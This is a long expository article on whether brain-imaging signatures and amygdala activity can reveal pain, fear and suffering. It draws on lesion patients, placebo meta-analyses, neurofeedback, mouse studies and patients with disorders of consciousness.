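Since each signature responds so little to what the others detect, a set of them could detect more kinds of suffering than any one alone. But it would also produce more false positives. If four tests each had a specificity of 92 percent and made their errors independently, at least one would flag about 28 percent of the people who weren't suffering. The set would also be limited to feelings that researchers can ethically produce in a scanner, such as brief distress at an upsetting picture, which excludes despair.

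The other option is a single marker for whatever unpleasant experiences have in common. Some researchers had already found local brain patterns that appear both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. Krishnan and colleagues rejected these as representations of pain because they also responded to disgust, unfairness and upsetting pictures. That breadth could be an advantage in a marker of suffering, but *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* notes that such shared responses may reflect either negative feeling or general arousal. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare unpleasant experiences with equally exciting pleasant ones, such as winning a large bet, rather than only with one another.

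## Can the signature and the suffering come apart?

A marker that responded only to pain could still fail to track suffering in two ways. A high score in someone who feels pain but doesn't mind it would show that the activity it measures is not sufficient for suffering, and a low score in someone in agony would show that the activity is not necessary. Researchers would rarely notice either error in ordinary volunteers, so they have to study people with brain injuries or change how much a stimulus hurts without changing the stimulus.

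### Patients who feel pain but don't mind it

In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described an indifference to pain after brain damage. One patient laughed contentedly when they hurt her palm, said that it hurt, and then held her hand out further. This condition, pain asymbolia, is very rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, a 2021 review, counts about 30 reported cases.

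Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda published the most careful study of pain asymbolia in 1988, and *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes it in detail. The study included six patients who were alert, had no dementia and could perceive pain, but reacted weakly or not at all to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. The researchers pricked and pinched them, applied painful heat and pressed hard on their muscles. None of the patients groaned or complained, and some laughed.

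The researchers also measured pain thresholds in three of the six, using an electric current. These patients first called the current painful at an average of 5.1 milliamperes, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few people, a real difference could easily go undetected. But the gap between the current that first hurt and the current they could no longer tolerate was over 600 percent larger in the patients. Feeling somewhat less pain would hardly explain such a large difference in tolerance.

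The philosopher Nikola Grahek called asymbolia "pain without painfulness". On this reading, patients still have the sensory part of pain but not the part that makes it unpleasant. Colin Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues instead that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. Their pain may be normal, but they no longer care about the harm it warns of.

Klein's reading better explains how Berthier's patients responded to threats. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they also failed to react properly when someone threatened to slap them or brought a needle toward their eyes, and five of the six ignored verbal threats. A missing ingredient in pain would not explain this, because threats don't cause pain. The two readings are compatible, however, since pain might stop feeling bad because the patient no longer cares about their body.

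If Grahek is right, these patients feel pain without suffering, but if Klein is right, they might still suffer, depending on whether pain can be bad for someone who doesn't care about it.

Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolia involves pain at all. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients said that a prick hurt, but also that she didn't know what the feeling was and that perhaps it was her heart. Two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Many patients also had trouble understanding language and may have misunderstood the questions. These are good reasons not to rely on a single remark, but they matter less for patients whose language was intact. Patients who never call anything painful may have a condition other than asymbolia.

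Lobotomy patients, like people with asymbolia, provide evidence for pain without suffering. Surgeons have sometimes used lobotomy as a last resort for chronic pain. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that these patients said their pain was as intense as before and still reacted automatically to harmful stimuli, but were no longer troubled by the pain.

Asymbolia would be a good test for the NPS, which didn't exist when Berthier's group examined its patients. A high score from a patient who laughed when pricked with a needle would suggest that the pattern is not sufficient for suffering. A low score would be hard to interpret, because all six of Berthier's patients had damage to the insula and the parietal operculum, where the NPS has many of its positive weights.

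### A patient who lost the "suffering" pathway

If damage to the insula stops people from minding pain, someone with almost no insula should mind it very little. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested a man they call Roger. When he was 28, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed 90 percent of his insula, 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides. He therefore lost most of what De Ridder and colleagues call the "suffering" pathway.

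Roger was 55 during the study. On four days, he put a hand into water at 0 °C and continuously rated either how intense the pain was or how unpleasant it was. Before each trial, he put the same hand into warm water. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him whether the water would be warm or cold. Because he has severe amnesia, the researchers repeated the rating instructions every 30 seconds.

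The cold water hurt him. In three of the four trials, his rating reached the maximum of 10, and in the other he pulled his hand out when his rating was 8.7. His ratings of unpleasantness were as extreme as his ratings of intensity. He kept his hand in for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. During one trial he shouted, "I want it out!" An expert who watched silent video clips without knowing the water temperature saw signs of pain on his face 36 percent of the time in cold water and never in warm water.

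Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala are not necessary for the suffering in pain. They suggest that these regions may help to regulate pain, which would explain why Roger reacted so strongly. This suggestion is more speculative, because the healthy men were 29 years old on average and Roger is only one person.

His brain had also had 27 years to reorganize. Feinstein and colleagues think this is a likely explanation, and they point out that if other regions can take over, the lost ones can't be necessary. This is correct, but it leaves open what the lost regions do in an intact brain. Someone who loses their right hand may learn to write with the left, but this doesn't show that they never wrote with the right.

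Roger still minded pain very much after losing nearly all of his insula, and it is unclear why Berthier's patients stopped minding it after losing only part of theirs. Timing may partly explain the difference, because Berthier's group tested its patients soon after their strokes. The location of the damage may also matter, since their lesions often extended into neighboring areas, including the secondary somatosensory cortex, which Roger still has on the left side. Feinstein and colleagues add that nobody had replicated the link between insula damage and asymbolia. But according to a 2025 review, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, insular damage sometimes causes asymbolia, and damage to the anterior cingulate makes pain less distressing.

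The evidence about the cingulate is also weaker than it looks. Surgeons who cut part of it to treat chronic pain often reported that patients were less distressed, but Feinstein and colleagues note that most of these studies had no proper control group. The only two studies that measured patients' responses to painful heat or cold after the operation found that the pain was both more intense and more unpleasant than before.

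Feinstein and colleagues tried to scan Roger in pain, but he couldn't keep still enough, so we don't know his NPS score. It could well be low, because he has almost no insula or anterior cingulate tissue left to produce a signal. A doctor who trusted a low score over his shouting would wrongly conclude that he wasn't suffering.

### Relief that barely changes the score

Brain injuries change the signal as well as the experience, but a placebo can change how much pain a healthy person reports while the brain and the stimulus stay the same. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) combined data from 603 healthy people in 20 studies. In most of the studies, participants received an inactive treatment, such as a cream, and were led to expect that it would reduce their pain.

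The researchers report the effects as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the average change divided by the standard deviation. This lets readers compare pain ratings with brain scores, which use different scales. The first row below covers all 20 studies. The second and third rows cover two of these studies that also tested the opioid remifentanil, and the last row covers a separate experiment.

| Change | Effect on pain ratings (*g*) | Effect on NPS score (*g*) |
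|---|---|---|
| Placebo, all 20 studies | −0.66 | −0.08 |
| Placebo, two opioid studies | −0.79 | −0.11 |
| Remifentanil, same two studies | −0.77 | −1.10 |
| Heat lowered by 0.4 °C | −0.63 | about −0.4 |

On average, placebos lowered pain ratings by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, but they lowered the NPS score only about as much as one would expect from cooling the stimulus by 0.1 °C. Remifentanil reduced the ratings about as much as a placebo did, but its effect on the score was ten times as large. The NPS can therefore give very different results for two people who report the same relief.

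Painful stimulation raised the score in 95 percent of participants, so the signature does work in these data. Placebos also had a small effect on the score, −0.22 among the people whose ratings responded most to the placebo. People who reported more relief tended to show a larger drop in the score, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.23).

One explanation is that the relief is real and the NPS doesn't detect it. The NPS mainly tracks the processing of damage signals, while a placebo may act later, when the brain's evaluation of those signals makes them more or less distressing. In that case, a high NPS score after a placebo would overstate how much the person is suffering.

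Another possibility is that placebos mostly change how people judge or report their pain. Someone who believes that a cream is a strong painkiller might rate the same sensation 40 instead of 50, because they expect it to hurt less or think the researcher expects it to. Zunhammer and colleagues considered the ratings at high risk of this kind of bias because they are self-reported. If this is the whole explanation, the score changed little because the pain did too.

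Both explanations predict lower ratings, so the ratings can't show which is right. Zunhammer and colleagues think placebos mainly affect later processes, including both the emotional side of pain and people's decisions about it. They also warn that a small effect on the NPS doesn't mean placebos leave the experience of pain unchanged.

The other signature, SIIPS1, does seem to account for part of the effect of placebos and expectations on pain ratings. This suggests that a placebo changes brain activity that the NPS doesn't measure. But SIIPS1 may partly reflect how people judge their pain, so it can't show whether a placebo changes the feeling or the judgment.

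A score that placebos don't change is useful to a company testing a painkiller, because a drop suggests that the drug affects the processing of damage signals. But the same property is a serious weakness for someone who wants to know whether a patient is suffering less. These studies used brief pain in healthy people, and a placebo might affect months of back pain differently.

### Signatures and facial expressions

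Flaws in people's pain ratings may partly explain why differences in those ratings are only weakly linked to NPS scores. Facial expressions don't depend on a rating scale, and they are among the few signs of pain available in infants and some patients.

In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, Picard, Kunz and colleagues (2024) compared healthy volunteers' facial expressions with their brain scans during brief, moderately painful heat. They scored each volunteer's facial movements on every trial and tested whether four existing signatures could predict them.

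| Signature | What it was trained to predict | Correlation with facial expression |
|---|---|---|
| NPS | Pain ratings as heat varies | 0.06 |
| SIIPS1 | Pain ratings beyond heat and the NPS | 0.07 |
| Thermal pain aversive signature | How negative heat pain feels | 0.05 |
| Pain value pattern | The value people place on future pain when weighing it against money | 0.02 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant. The third signature is the most relevant to suffering, because researchers trained it on ratings of how bad the pain felt, but it did no better than the others.

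Picard and colleagues then trained a new signature to predict the facial expressions. Its predictions correlated with the real expressions at 0.54 on trials left out of the training. It had very little in common with the older signatures. When heat hurt but the volunteer's face showed nothing, the new signature scored no higher than it did for harmless warmth.

This last result suggests that the new signature partly measures making a face. Activity in the motor cortex alone also predicted the expressions, though less well than activity across the whole brain. The researchers didn't test other facial movements, such as a faked grimace, so we can't tell how specific the signature is to pain.

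We also can't conclude that the older signatures failed to detect pain, because people suppress their expressions around others, and some people's faces barely move whatever they feel. But a doctor who checked the NPS against an unresponsive patient's face could easily get conflicting results, and the patient couldn't give a pain rating to resolve the conflict.

### Models built for one person

If brains differ too much for one signature to suit everyone, researchers could build a separate model for each patient. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*. They studied fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain without any obvious stimulus. They enrolled three women, but only two completed enough sessions for the main analysis (23 and 28). In each session, the women continuously rated their pain during three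 ten-minute scans. Before the second scan, they tightened their muscles or raised a leg to make the pain vary.

The researchers measured how the signals in each pair of regions changed together from moment to moment, rather than how active each region was. For each woman, they trained a model on all but one of her sessions and used it to predict her ratings in the remaining one. The correlation between real and predicted ratings from minute to minute was 0.40 for the first woman and 0.51 for the second. When the researchers averaged over whole sessions, it rose to 0.61 and 0.65.

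This is an impressive result for pain that researchers did not induce with a heat probe. But neither model could predict the other woman's pain. The first woman's model relied heavily on brain regions involved in memory, and the second's on regions involved in movement and touch. A general signature for long-lasting pain, which researchers had developed on groups of people, also failed to predict either woman's pain.

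Two people are too few to tell us how common such differences are. The differences also don't show that the women's brains produce pain in different ways. The researchers had no painless comparison condition that was equally demanding or noticeable, so each model could have used anything that changed with the ratings. Lee and colleagues mention memory, salience and the effort of examining one's own pain as possibilities. The women also differed in how long they had been ill and which medicines they took.

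The models also needed a lot of data. When Lee and colleagues used only the first 12 sessions from each woman, the predictions no longer worked, although 12 sessions chosen at random from the whole period were usually enough to predict pain from minute to minute. A model seems to need examples from many days. Each example also needs a pain rating, so researchers can't build a model for a patient who has never been able to report pain. They might build one in advance for someone who expects to lose the ability to communicate, but they would have to assume that it stayed accurate as the illness changed the brain.

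### Does changing the pattern change the pain?

All these models predict ratings, but that doesn't show that the activity they measure produces pain. Smoke predicts fire, but blowing the smoke away won't put the fire out. To test whether a pattern causes pain, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether the pain changes too.

In *Modulating subjective pain perception with decoded Montreal Neurological Institute-space neurofeedback* (2024), Berman, Cushing and colleagues randomly assigned seven people to learn to raise their SIIPS1 score and nine to learn to lower it. On three consecutive days, the participants watched moving dots in the scanner and tried to make a circle on the screen grow by changing their brain activity. A larger circle earned them more money, up to $20 a day. Nobody told them what the circle measured or how to control it, and they received no painful stimuli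 during the training.

The group rewarded for lowering SIIPS1 learned to do so, but the other group did not reliably learn to raise it. The training had no detectable effect on the NPS, so the participants weren't simply lowering activity in every region related to pain.

On the fifth day, the participants received painful heat between further rounds of training. In the group that had learned to lower SIIPS1, people with lower scores also gave lower pain ratings. The other group showed no such link. Berman and colleagues conclude that changing the pattern can change the experience of pain.

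This goes further than the evidence allows. The link comes from comparing nine people in the same group, and their scores weren't randomly assigned. Someone who was unusually relaxed that day, for example, might have found it easier to lower the score and also minded the heat less. Berman and colleagues did randomly assign people to the two groups, but they don't report that the group trained to lower SIIPS1 ended up in less pain than the other. That result would have been much stronger evidence.

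The researchers also reset the heat on the fifth day to the level that each person rated 50 out of 100. If the training had made someone generally less sensitive to pain, the researchers would have turned up the heat, which would have hidden the change. The ratings therefore can't show whether the same heat hurt less than before training.

Participants' expectations are another problem. At the end, 14 of the 16 believed they had been in the group learning to reduce pain-related activity. This belief was about equally common in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. But people who saw large circles may have expected more relief than those who saw small ones, which could have produced a link within the successful group.

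Researchers could run a better test by training many more people, giving some of them false feedback, and applying the same heat before and after. They could also ask about intensity and unpleasantness separately, since the participants in this study rated only how painful the heat was. Even a clear result for SIIPS1 might not apply to the NPS. Berman and colleagues think people could learn to change their NPS score without feeling any different, because something similar seems to have happened in their earlier fear experiments.

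## Does amygdala activity show fear?

Fear can be as hard to bear as pain, and a marker built for pain may miss it. The media often call the amygdala, a small almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe, the brain's "fear center", and some researchers describe it in much the same way. *Role of the Amygdala in the Complex Relationship Between Sleep and Anxiety*, a recent review, gives fear processing as the amygdala's primary function. If that were right, a doctor could look for fear in an unresponsive patient by checking the amygdala, but much of the evidence comes from rodents, which can't tell anyone whether they are afraid.

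### The threat circuit

In a typical experiment, researchers play a tone to a rat and then give it a shock. The rat soon freezes at the tone alone, and its heart rate changes. Most researchers call this fear conditioning, though some prefer "threat conditioning" because nobody knows what the rat feels. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, describe how a circuit in the amygdala controls these responses:

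1. The lateral nucleus of the amygdala receives information about the threat.
2. It activates the central nucleus, which starts the freezing and the bodily changes that support it.
3. It also activates the basal nucleus, which works through the nucleus accumbens to control actions such as avoidance.

*Wired to Connect* quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's account of the two routes by which information reaches the amygdala. The "low road" runs directly from the thalamus and is fast, but it carries only a crude representation of the stimulus. The "high road" passes through the cortex and is slower but more precise. Because the low road is faster, a hiker can start to jump back from a curved stick before seeing that it isn't a snake.

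The different responses also depend on different regions downstream of the amygdala. Damage to the hypothalamus can disrupt a rat's bodily response to a threat but leave freezing intact, as Fanselow and Pennington (2018) note in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages*. Damage to the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, can do the opposite. So even in a rat, the absence of one response doesn't show that the amygdala is inactive.

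### Does the circuit produce the feeling?

LeDoux used to call this circuit the "fear system", but he now considers that a mistake, according to *Understanding Emotions*. He and Pine argue that one system, which includes the amygdala, detects threats and controls defensive responses, largely without consciousness, while another produces the feeling of fear. They place the second system in areas of the cortex involved in attention and working memory, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex. They think these areas also make us aware of things that aren't frightening. On this view, the amygdala contributes to the feeling of fear only indirectly, for example by arousing the brain and body.

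LeDoux and Pine point out that people's reports of fear don't correlate well with their behavior or bodily responses. When researchers flash a threatening picture too briefly for people to notice it, the amygdala responds and the body reacts, but people don't report fear. The same happens in some patients with blindsight, who can't consciously see part of their surroundings because of damage to the visual cortex. LeDoux and Pine also cite patients who can still feel fear after damage to the amygdala.

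Other researchers think the same circuit produces both the responses and the feeling. *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* attributes a strong version of this view to Jaak Panksepp, who held that it was true of rats as well as humans. Fanselow and Pennington similarly propose that a "central fear generator", which includes but isn't limited to the amygdala, drives behavior, bodily changes and felt fear together.

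They suggest that a feeling needs a stronger signal than a bodily response does, which would explain the results with unnoticed pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person starts to sweat when the generator's output reaches 20 and to feel afraid when it reaches 50. A picture that raises the output to 30 would make the person sweat without feeling afraid, even though one circuit controls both. This explanation is plausible, so neither the unnoticed pictures nor blindsight can settle the dispute.

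Fanselow and Pennington add that they know of no case in which someone felt fear without a bodily or behavioral response. If the systems behind the feeling and the responses were completely independent, we would expect to find such cases. But LeDoux and Pine accept that the defensive circuit can influence the feeling, so their view can also explain why the feeling and the responses usually occur together.

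The dispute has practical consequences. LeDoux and Pine note that drug developers often test whether a new compound makes rodents spend more time in bright, open places, which they normally avoid. Drugs that pass this test don't consistently make patients less afraid or anxious. Fanselow and Pennington reply that some drugs tested this way do help, and they worry that the two-system view would make it impossible to study fear scientifically in animals and young children. That would be a serious loss, but it isn't evidence against the view.

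Under either theory, weak amygdala activity is poor evidence of fear. Strong activity would be good evidence if Fanselow and Pennington are right, at least in someone awake and healthy. If LeDoux and Pine are right, it might show only that the brain has detected a threat, which could happen in an unresponsive patient who feels nothing.

### People with little or no amygdala

A woman known as S.M. has extensive damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, caused by the very rare Urbach-Wiethe disease. Justin Feinstein, who later tested Roger's response to cold water, tried with his colleagues to frighten her. They describe the results in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011).

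S.M. had often said that she hated snakes, but at an exotic pet store she held one for over three minutes and said, "This is so cool!" She never rated her fear there above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes, and the researchers had to stop her from touching a tarantula. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark hallways and startled an actor by poking him in the head. She felt little or no fear while watching ten frightening film clips, but she said that most people would find them scary, so she seems to understand what fear is.

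For three months, she also used a handheld device three times a day to rate her feelings on a list of 50 words. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to "afraid", "scared", "nervous" and "fearful". Her highest average rating was for "fearless".

These results suggest that the amygdala is important for fear of external threats, though S.M. is only one person. She also gave the lowest rating to "guilty" and "ashamed", so her deficit may extend beyond fear. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites another patient with amygdala damage who expressed a normal range of emotion, and two-week-old monkeys that grimaced and screamed more than usual in social encounters after amygdala damage.

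S.M. can be distressed. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she was once nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. She remembers being upset and angry about these events, but not afraid. An inactive amygdala would therefore not rule out suffering, even if it ruled out fear.

Amygdala damage doesn't rule out fear. Feinstein and colleagues predicted that a threat from inside the body might frighten S.M. by acting on the brainstem instead of the amygdala. They then had her and two other women with amygdala damage each take one deep breath of gas containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which can cause a brief feeling of suffocation (University of Iowa, *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats*, 2013).

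All three patients panicked. They gasped and tried to tear off their masks, and S.M. cried for help. Only 3 of the 12 healthy participants panicked. The researchers suggest that a healthy amygdala may normally inhibit panic, but three patients are too few to establish this. Before they inhaled the gas, many of the healthy participants had begun to sweat and their hearts had sped up, but the patients showed no such anticipation.

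The women described the experience as completely new and called it "panic". The British Psychological Society asked whether the women had felt fear as other people do. We can't be sure they did, but S.M. uses words for fear correctly in conversation, and people who thought they were suffocating would have good reason to be afraid.

Fanselow and Pennington don't find the result surprising, because they think responses to the most immediate threats, such as suffocation, depend more on the periaqueductal gray, which the disease had left intact. They also point out that the patients had both the feeling and the bodily response, whereas the two-system theory predicts that amygdala damage should remove the bodily response and spare the feeling. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the amygdala isn't necessary for fear than it is evidence for two separate systems.

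This is a serious limitation for doctors. A patient on a ventilator who can't get enough air is in a situation more like inhaling the gas than holding a snake, and could be terrified without any amygdala activity.

### Faces, rewards and novelty

The amygdala responds to much besides threats, so its activity may not be useful even as positive evidence of fear. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett says in the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes* that amygdala neurons are more likely to act as a sentinel for learning about "threat and reward" than to compute fear.

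*Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat* (Visser, Bathelt and colleagues, 2021) compared learned threats with harmless pictures in the same people. It combined three studies, with 98 volunteers in total, who saw two faces with neutral expressions and two houses. One face and one house each came with an electric shock on 6 of 13 showings. The other face and house never came with a shock, and volunteers had to learn which pictures were safe.

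The amygdala responded more to the faces than to the houses, and more to the safe pictures than to those that predicted a shock. Someone looking only at amygdala activity could have guessed fairly well whether a volunteer was viewing a face, but would have tended to mistake the safe pictures for the threatening ones, and vice versa. The threatening pictures did produce stronger responses in other regions, including the anterior insula, the middle cingulate cortex and the thalamus.

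Other studies of people have often failed to find the amygdala response that research on rodents would lead us to expect. Fullana, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Neural signatures of human fear conditioning*, combined 27 fMRI studies with a total of 677 participants and, as Visser and colleagues report, found no amygdala activation. *Dysregulation of threat neurocircuitry during fear extinction* even found that amygdala activity fell when people saw a cue that predicted something unpleasant.

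Scanners get a poor signal from the amygdala, which lies deep in the brain near air-filled cavities. But this can't explain the result of Visser and colleagues, because the same scans detected the amygdala's response to faces. Blood oxygen can also show the difference between aversive and neutral cues. *Hemodynamic responses in amygdala and hippocampus distinguish between aversive and neutral cues* found that oxygen levels in a rat's amygdala clearly distinguished the two after ten training trials.

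The amygdala's response may instead be brief. *Resting-state connectivity of the amygdala is altered following Pavlovian fear conditioning* cites studies in which the amygdala responded to a threatening cue early in training but less as training continued. An analysis that averages over the whole experiment could easily miss this. *Imaging Conditioned Fear Circuitry Using Awake Rodent fMRI* found a similar decline in rats over only three presentations of a cue. The rats may have learned that the cue no longer predicted a shock, or the cue may have lost its novelty. If lost novelty explains part of the decline, the early response wasn't purely a response to threat.

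Results also depend on how researchers analyze the scans. In the study of resting-state connectivity, researchers found no effect in the amygdala when they searched the whole brain, but they did find one when they outlined each person's amygdala and analyzed only that region. Negative results are therefore weak evidence that the human amygdala plays no part in learning about threats. And if researchers disagree about whether they can detect the response in groups of cooperative volunteers, a doctor can't safely infer that a single patient is calm from a scan that shows no response.

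### A signature of felt fear

A fear signature could combine activity from the amygdala and other regions, much as the Neurologic Pain Signature combines activity from many regions. In *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built one from scans of 67 healthy students. Each student viewed 80 photographs of people, animals and scenes, many of them threatening, and imagined being in the situation shown. After each photo, they rated their fear from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each person's brain activity at each level of fear and trained a set of voxel weights to predict the ratings.

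In forced-choice tests on 20 new volunteers, the signature distinguished high from low fear with 100 percent accuracy, and high from moderate fear with 90 percent accuracy. As with pain, it did worse on single trials, where its predictions correlated with ratings at about 0.4 on average.

The table gives the correlations between actual fear ratings and several kinds of prediction. The third group came from another laboratory, where people had rated their fear of various animals before the scan. The last two rows use signatures that other researchers built for different purposes.

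| Basis for the prediction | Original group (67) | New group (20) | Other laboratory (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear signature | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Amygdala only | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| General negative emotion signature | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Conditioned threat signature | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Amygdala activity contains some information about fear, but much less than activity across the whole brain does. Zhou and colleagues could predict fear almost as well as possible from about 10,000 randomly chosen voxels, as long as they came from all over the brain. On their own, the areas of cortex that LeDoux and Pine emphasize also predicted fear considerably less well than the whole brain. This counts against a simple version of either theory, but not decisively, because a region can help predict a feeling without helping produce it.

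To test whether the signature was specific to felt fear, Zhou and colleagues first applied it to experiments in which a sound or picture predicted a shock. It distinguished these cues from safe ones with 57 and 62 percent accuracy, neither reliably better than chance. The conditioned threat signature distinguished the visual cues with 93 percent accuracy. Its weights were almost uncorrelated with those of the fear signature (*r* = 0.02). Zhou and colleagues conclude that felt fear and the response to a learned threat have different brain patterns.

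This fits the two-system view, but it may also reveal a weakness in the fear signature. Someone waiting for a real shock may well be more afraid than someone looking at a photo of a snarling dog. If the volunteers in the shock experiments were afraid, the signature did not detect their fear. It may track how frightening people find a picture rather than fear in general. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two signatures came from different tasks and stimuli, and say researchers should compare them under matched conditions.

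Other people also rated the photos for several emotions. The average signature response to a photo correlated 0.77 with how frightening people found it, 0.66 with how arousing, and 0.60 to 0.64 with how sad, disgusting or anger-provoking. The signature therefore follows fear more closely than other emotions, but the differences are modest. None of these comparisons set fear against pleasant experiences that were equally arousing.

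*Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* made a more direct comparison by training one model to predict people's reported fear and another to predict their bodily responses. The two measures were correlated, but the amygdala and insula mainly helped to predict the bodily responses, while parts of the prefrontal cortex mainly helped to predict the reported fear. This is roughly what LeDoux and Pine would expect. But a model trained on reports may also pick up activity from judging and describing one's feelings, which can involve the same prefrontal areas.

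A broader signature may be more useful for detecting suffering. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* uses one that Čeko, Wager and colleagues developed to predict how bad an experience feels. The signature responds to painful heat and pressure, unpleasant photos and unpleasant sounds, but does not track how strongly people feel about pleasant stimuli. This makes it better for distinguishing distress from excitement than a comparison between fear and sadness.

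The researchers used the signature to estimate people's distress from moment to moment as they waited for a threat, since asking for constant ratings might have changed how they felt. A doctor would want to use a signature in a similar way. But without ratings, it is hard to check whether the signature measures the distress of waiting as well as it measures the reaction to something unpleasant.

### Neurons that make pain aversive

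A scanner averages over the many neurons in each voxel, so the amygdala may contain more specific information than any of these studies could detect. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) looked for such information in mice, using tiny head-mounted microscopes to observe individual neurons in the basolateral amygdala, which includes the lateral and basal nuclei.

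About 24 percent of the active neurons responded to harmful heat, harmful cold or a pinprick. Many of these also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste or a loud noise, but about 6 percent of all the neurons responded only to harmful stimuli. When the mice drank sugar water, 18 percent of the total responded. More than a third of these sugar-responsive neurons also responded to harmful stimuli, and the two groups were mixed together in the same tissue. A scan that averaged over this tissue could easily show similar activity for harmful heat and sugar water.

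Corder and colleagues then tested what the pain-responsive neurons do. They used genetically altered mice in which neurons active during pinpricks produced a receptor. A drug that acts on this receptor could later silence those neurons. The drug had no effect on pain behavior in mice without the receptor.

With the neurons silenced, the mice still detected harmful stimuli and pulled their paws away. But they paid less attention to the paw afterward and made less effort to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, they entered the extreme areas more often and stayed longer. They still avoided the exposed parts of a raised maze, a common test of anxiety, and still preferred sugar water to plain water, so the silencing had not simply made them passive or indifferent to everything.

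The researchers also studied mice with nerve injuries that made even a light touch seem painful. Silencing the neurons that responded to touch in these mice reduced their attempts to escape, but their paws remained just as sensitive.

These experiments are better evidence than a regional BOLD signal because they can separate neurons that respond to pain from nearby neurons that respond to sugar. They also change the activity and measure what happens, whereas a brain signature only shows which activity accompanies a feeling. The drug's effect is temporary, so a mouse's brain has little time to reorganize in the way Roger's may have.

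A more recent mouse study of severe facial pain, *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions*, found a similar division in part of the thalamus, with one group of neurons involved in nociception and another in pain-related anxiety. If this kind of separation is common, brain scans may often fail to show the difference between detecting harm and being distressed by it.

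But researchers still have to infer the mice's feelings from their behavior. The silencing may have made the pain less unpleasant, as the title of Corder and colleagues' paper suggests, or it may have left the pain just as bad and reduced the mice's drive to do anything about it. The maze and sugar tests don't rule out the second possibility, because the lost drive could be specific to pain. LeDoux and Pine would add that attending to a paw and fleeing from heat are defensive behaviors, and that a treatment can reduce such behaviors in rodents without making people feel better.

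The evidence from people is mixed. Corder and colleagues cite reports that damage to the basolateral amygdala can leave people able to recognize a harmful stimulus but not bothered by it. But Roger, who had lost his entire amygdala, still found the cold water extremely unpleasant.

A person could report whether pain still felt bad after researchers silenced the relevant neurons. Some epilepsy patients already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, so researchers could briefly disrupt activity in the amygdala and ask about pain. But a pulse of current affects all the neurons near the electrode, including those that respond to rewards, so the test would lose much of the precision that made the mouse experiments convincing.

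## What do brain scans show about pain in vegetative and minimally conscious patients?

After a severe brain injury, some people come out of a coma, open their eyes, and go through cycles of sleep and waking, but still can't communicate, so they can't tell anyone whether they are in pain. Doctors diagnose most of these patients as being in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. *Pain Perception in Disorder of Consciousness* (Calabrò, Pignolo and colleagues, 2021) lists the criteria for a *vegetative state*, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome: the patient shows no awareness of self or surroundings, makes no purposeful response to any stimulus, and shows no sign of understanding or using language. Patients in a *minimally conscious state* show inconsistent signs of awareness. For example, a patient may follow relatives with his eyes and sometimes stick out his tongue when asked.

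Vegetative patients show no signs of awareness, but they may still be aware. In *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, Markl, Yu and colleagues (2013) warn that doctors who assume these patients are unaware, and so can't feel pain, could perform minor surgery on them without anesthesia. Many doctors seem to doubt that these patients are unaware. In a European survey of 2,059 medical and paramedical professionals, 56 percent of the doctors said that vegetative patients can feel pain, and 96 percent said the same of minimally conscious patients, according to Pistoia, Sacco and colleagues (2016) in *Disorders of Consciousness*.

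### Reflexes, grimaces and heart rate

When a doctor presses hard on a patient's fingernail, the patient may stiffen into a fixed posture, pull the hand away, or reach for the painful spot with the other hand. Calabrò and colleagues link stiffening to the brainstem, pulling away to other regions below the cortex, and reaching to the cortex. Reaching for the painful spot is therefore fairly good evidence of awareness, but the other two reactions can be reflexes.

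Heart rate, blood pressure and similar signs don't reliably indicate conscious pain, according to research on general anesthesia cited by Boly, Faymonville and colleagues (2008) in *Perception of pain in the minimally conscious state with PET activation*. Grimaces are also ambiguous. Kassubek, Juengling and colleagues (2003), in *Activation of a residual cortical network during painful stimulation*, note that even a careful examiner can hardly tell whether a vegetative patient's grimace involves the cortex or only deeper parts of the brain.

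Calabrò and colleagues are more hopeful about detailed measures of how heart rate varies. In some patients, these measures correlate with scores on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, the standard bedside test of consciousness. The correlation may show that the cortex helps regulate the heart, but the cortex can do that without producing pain.

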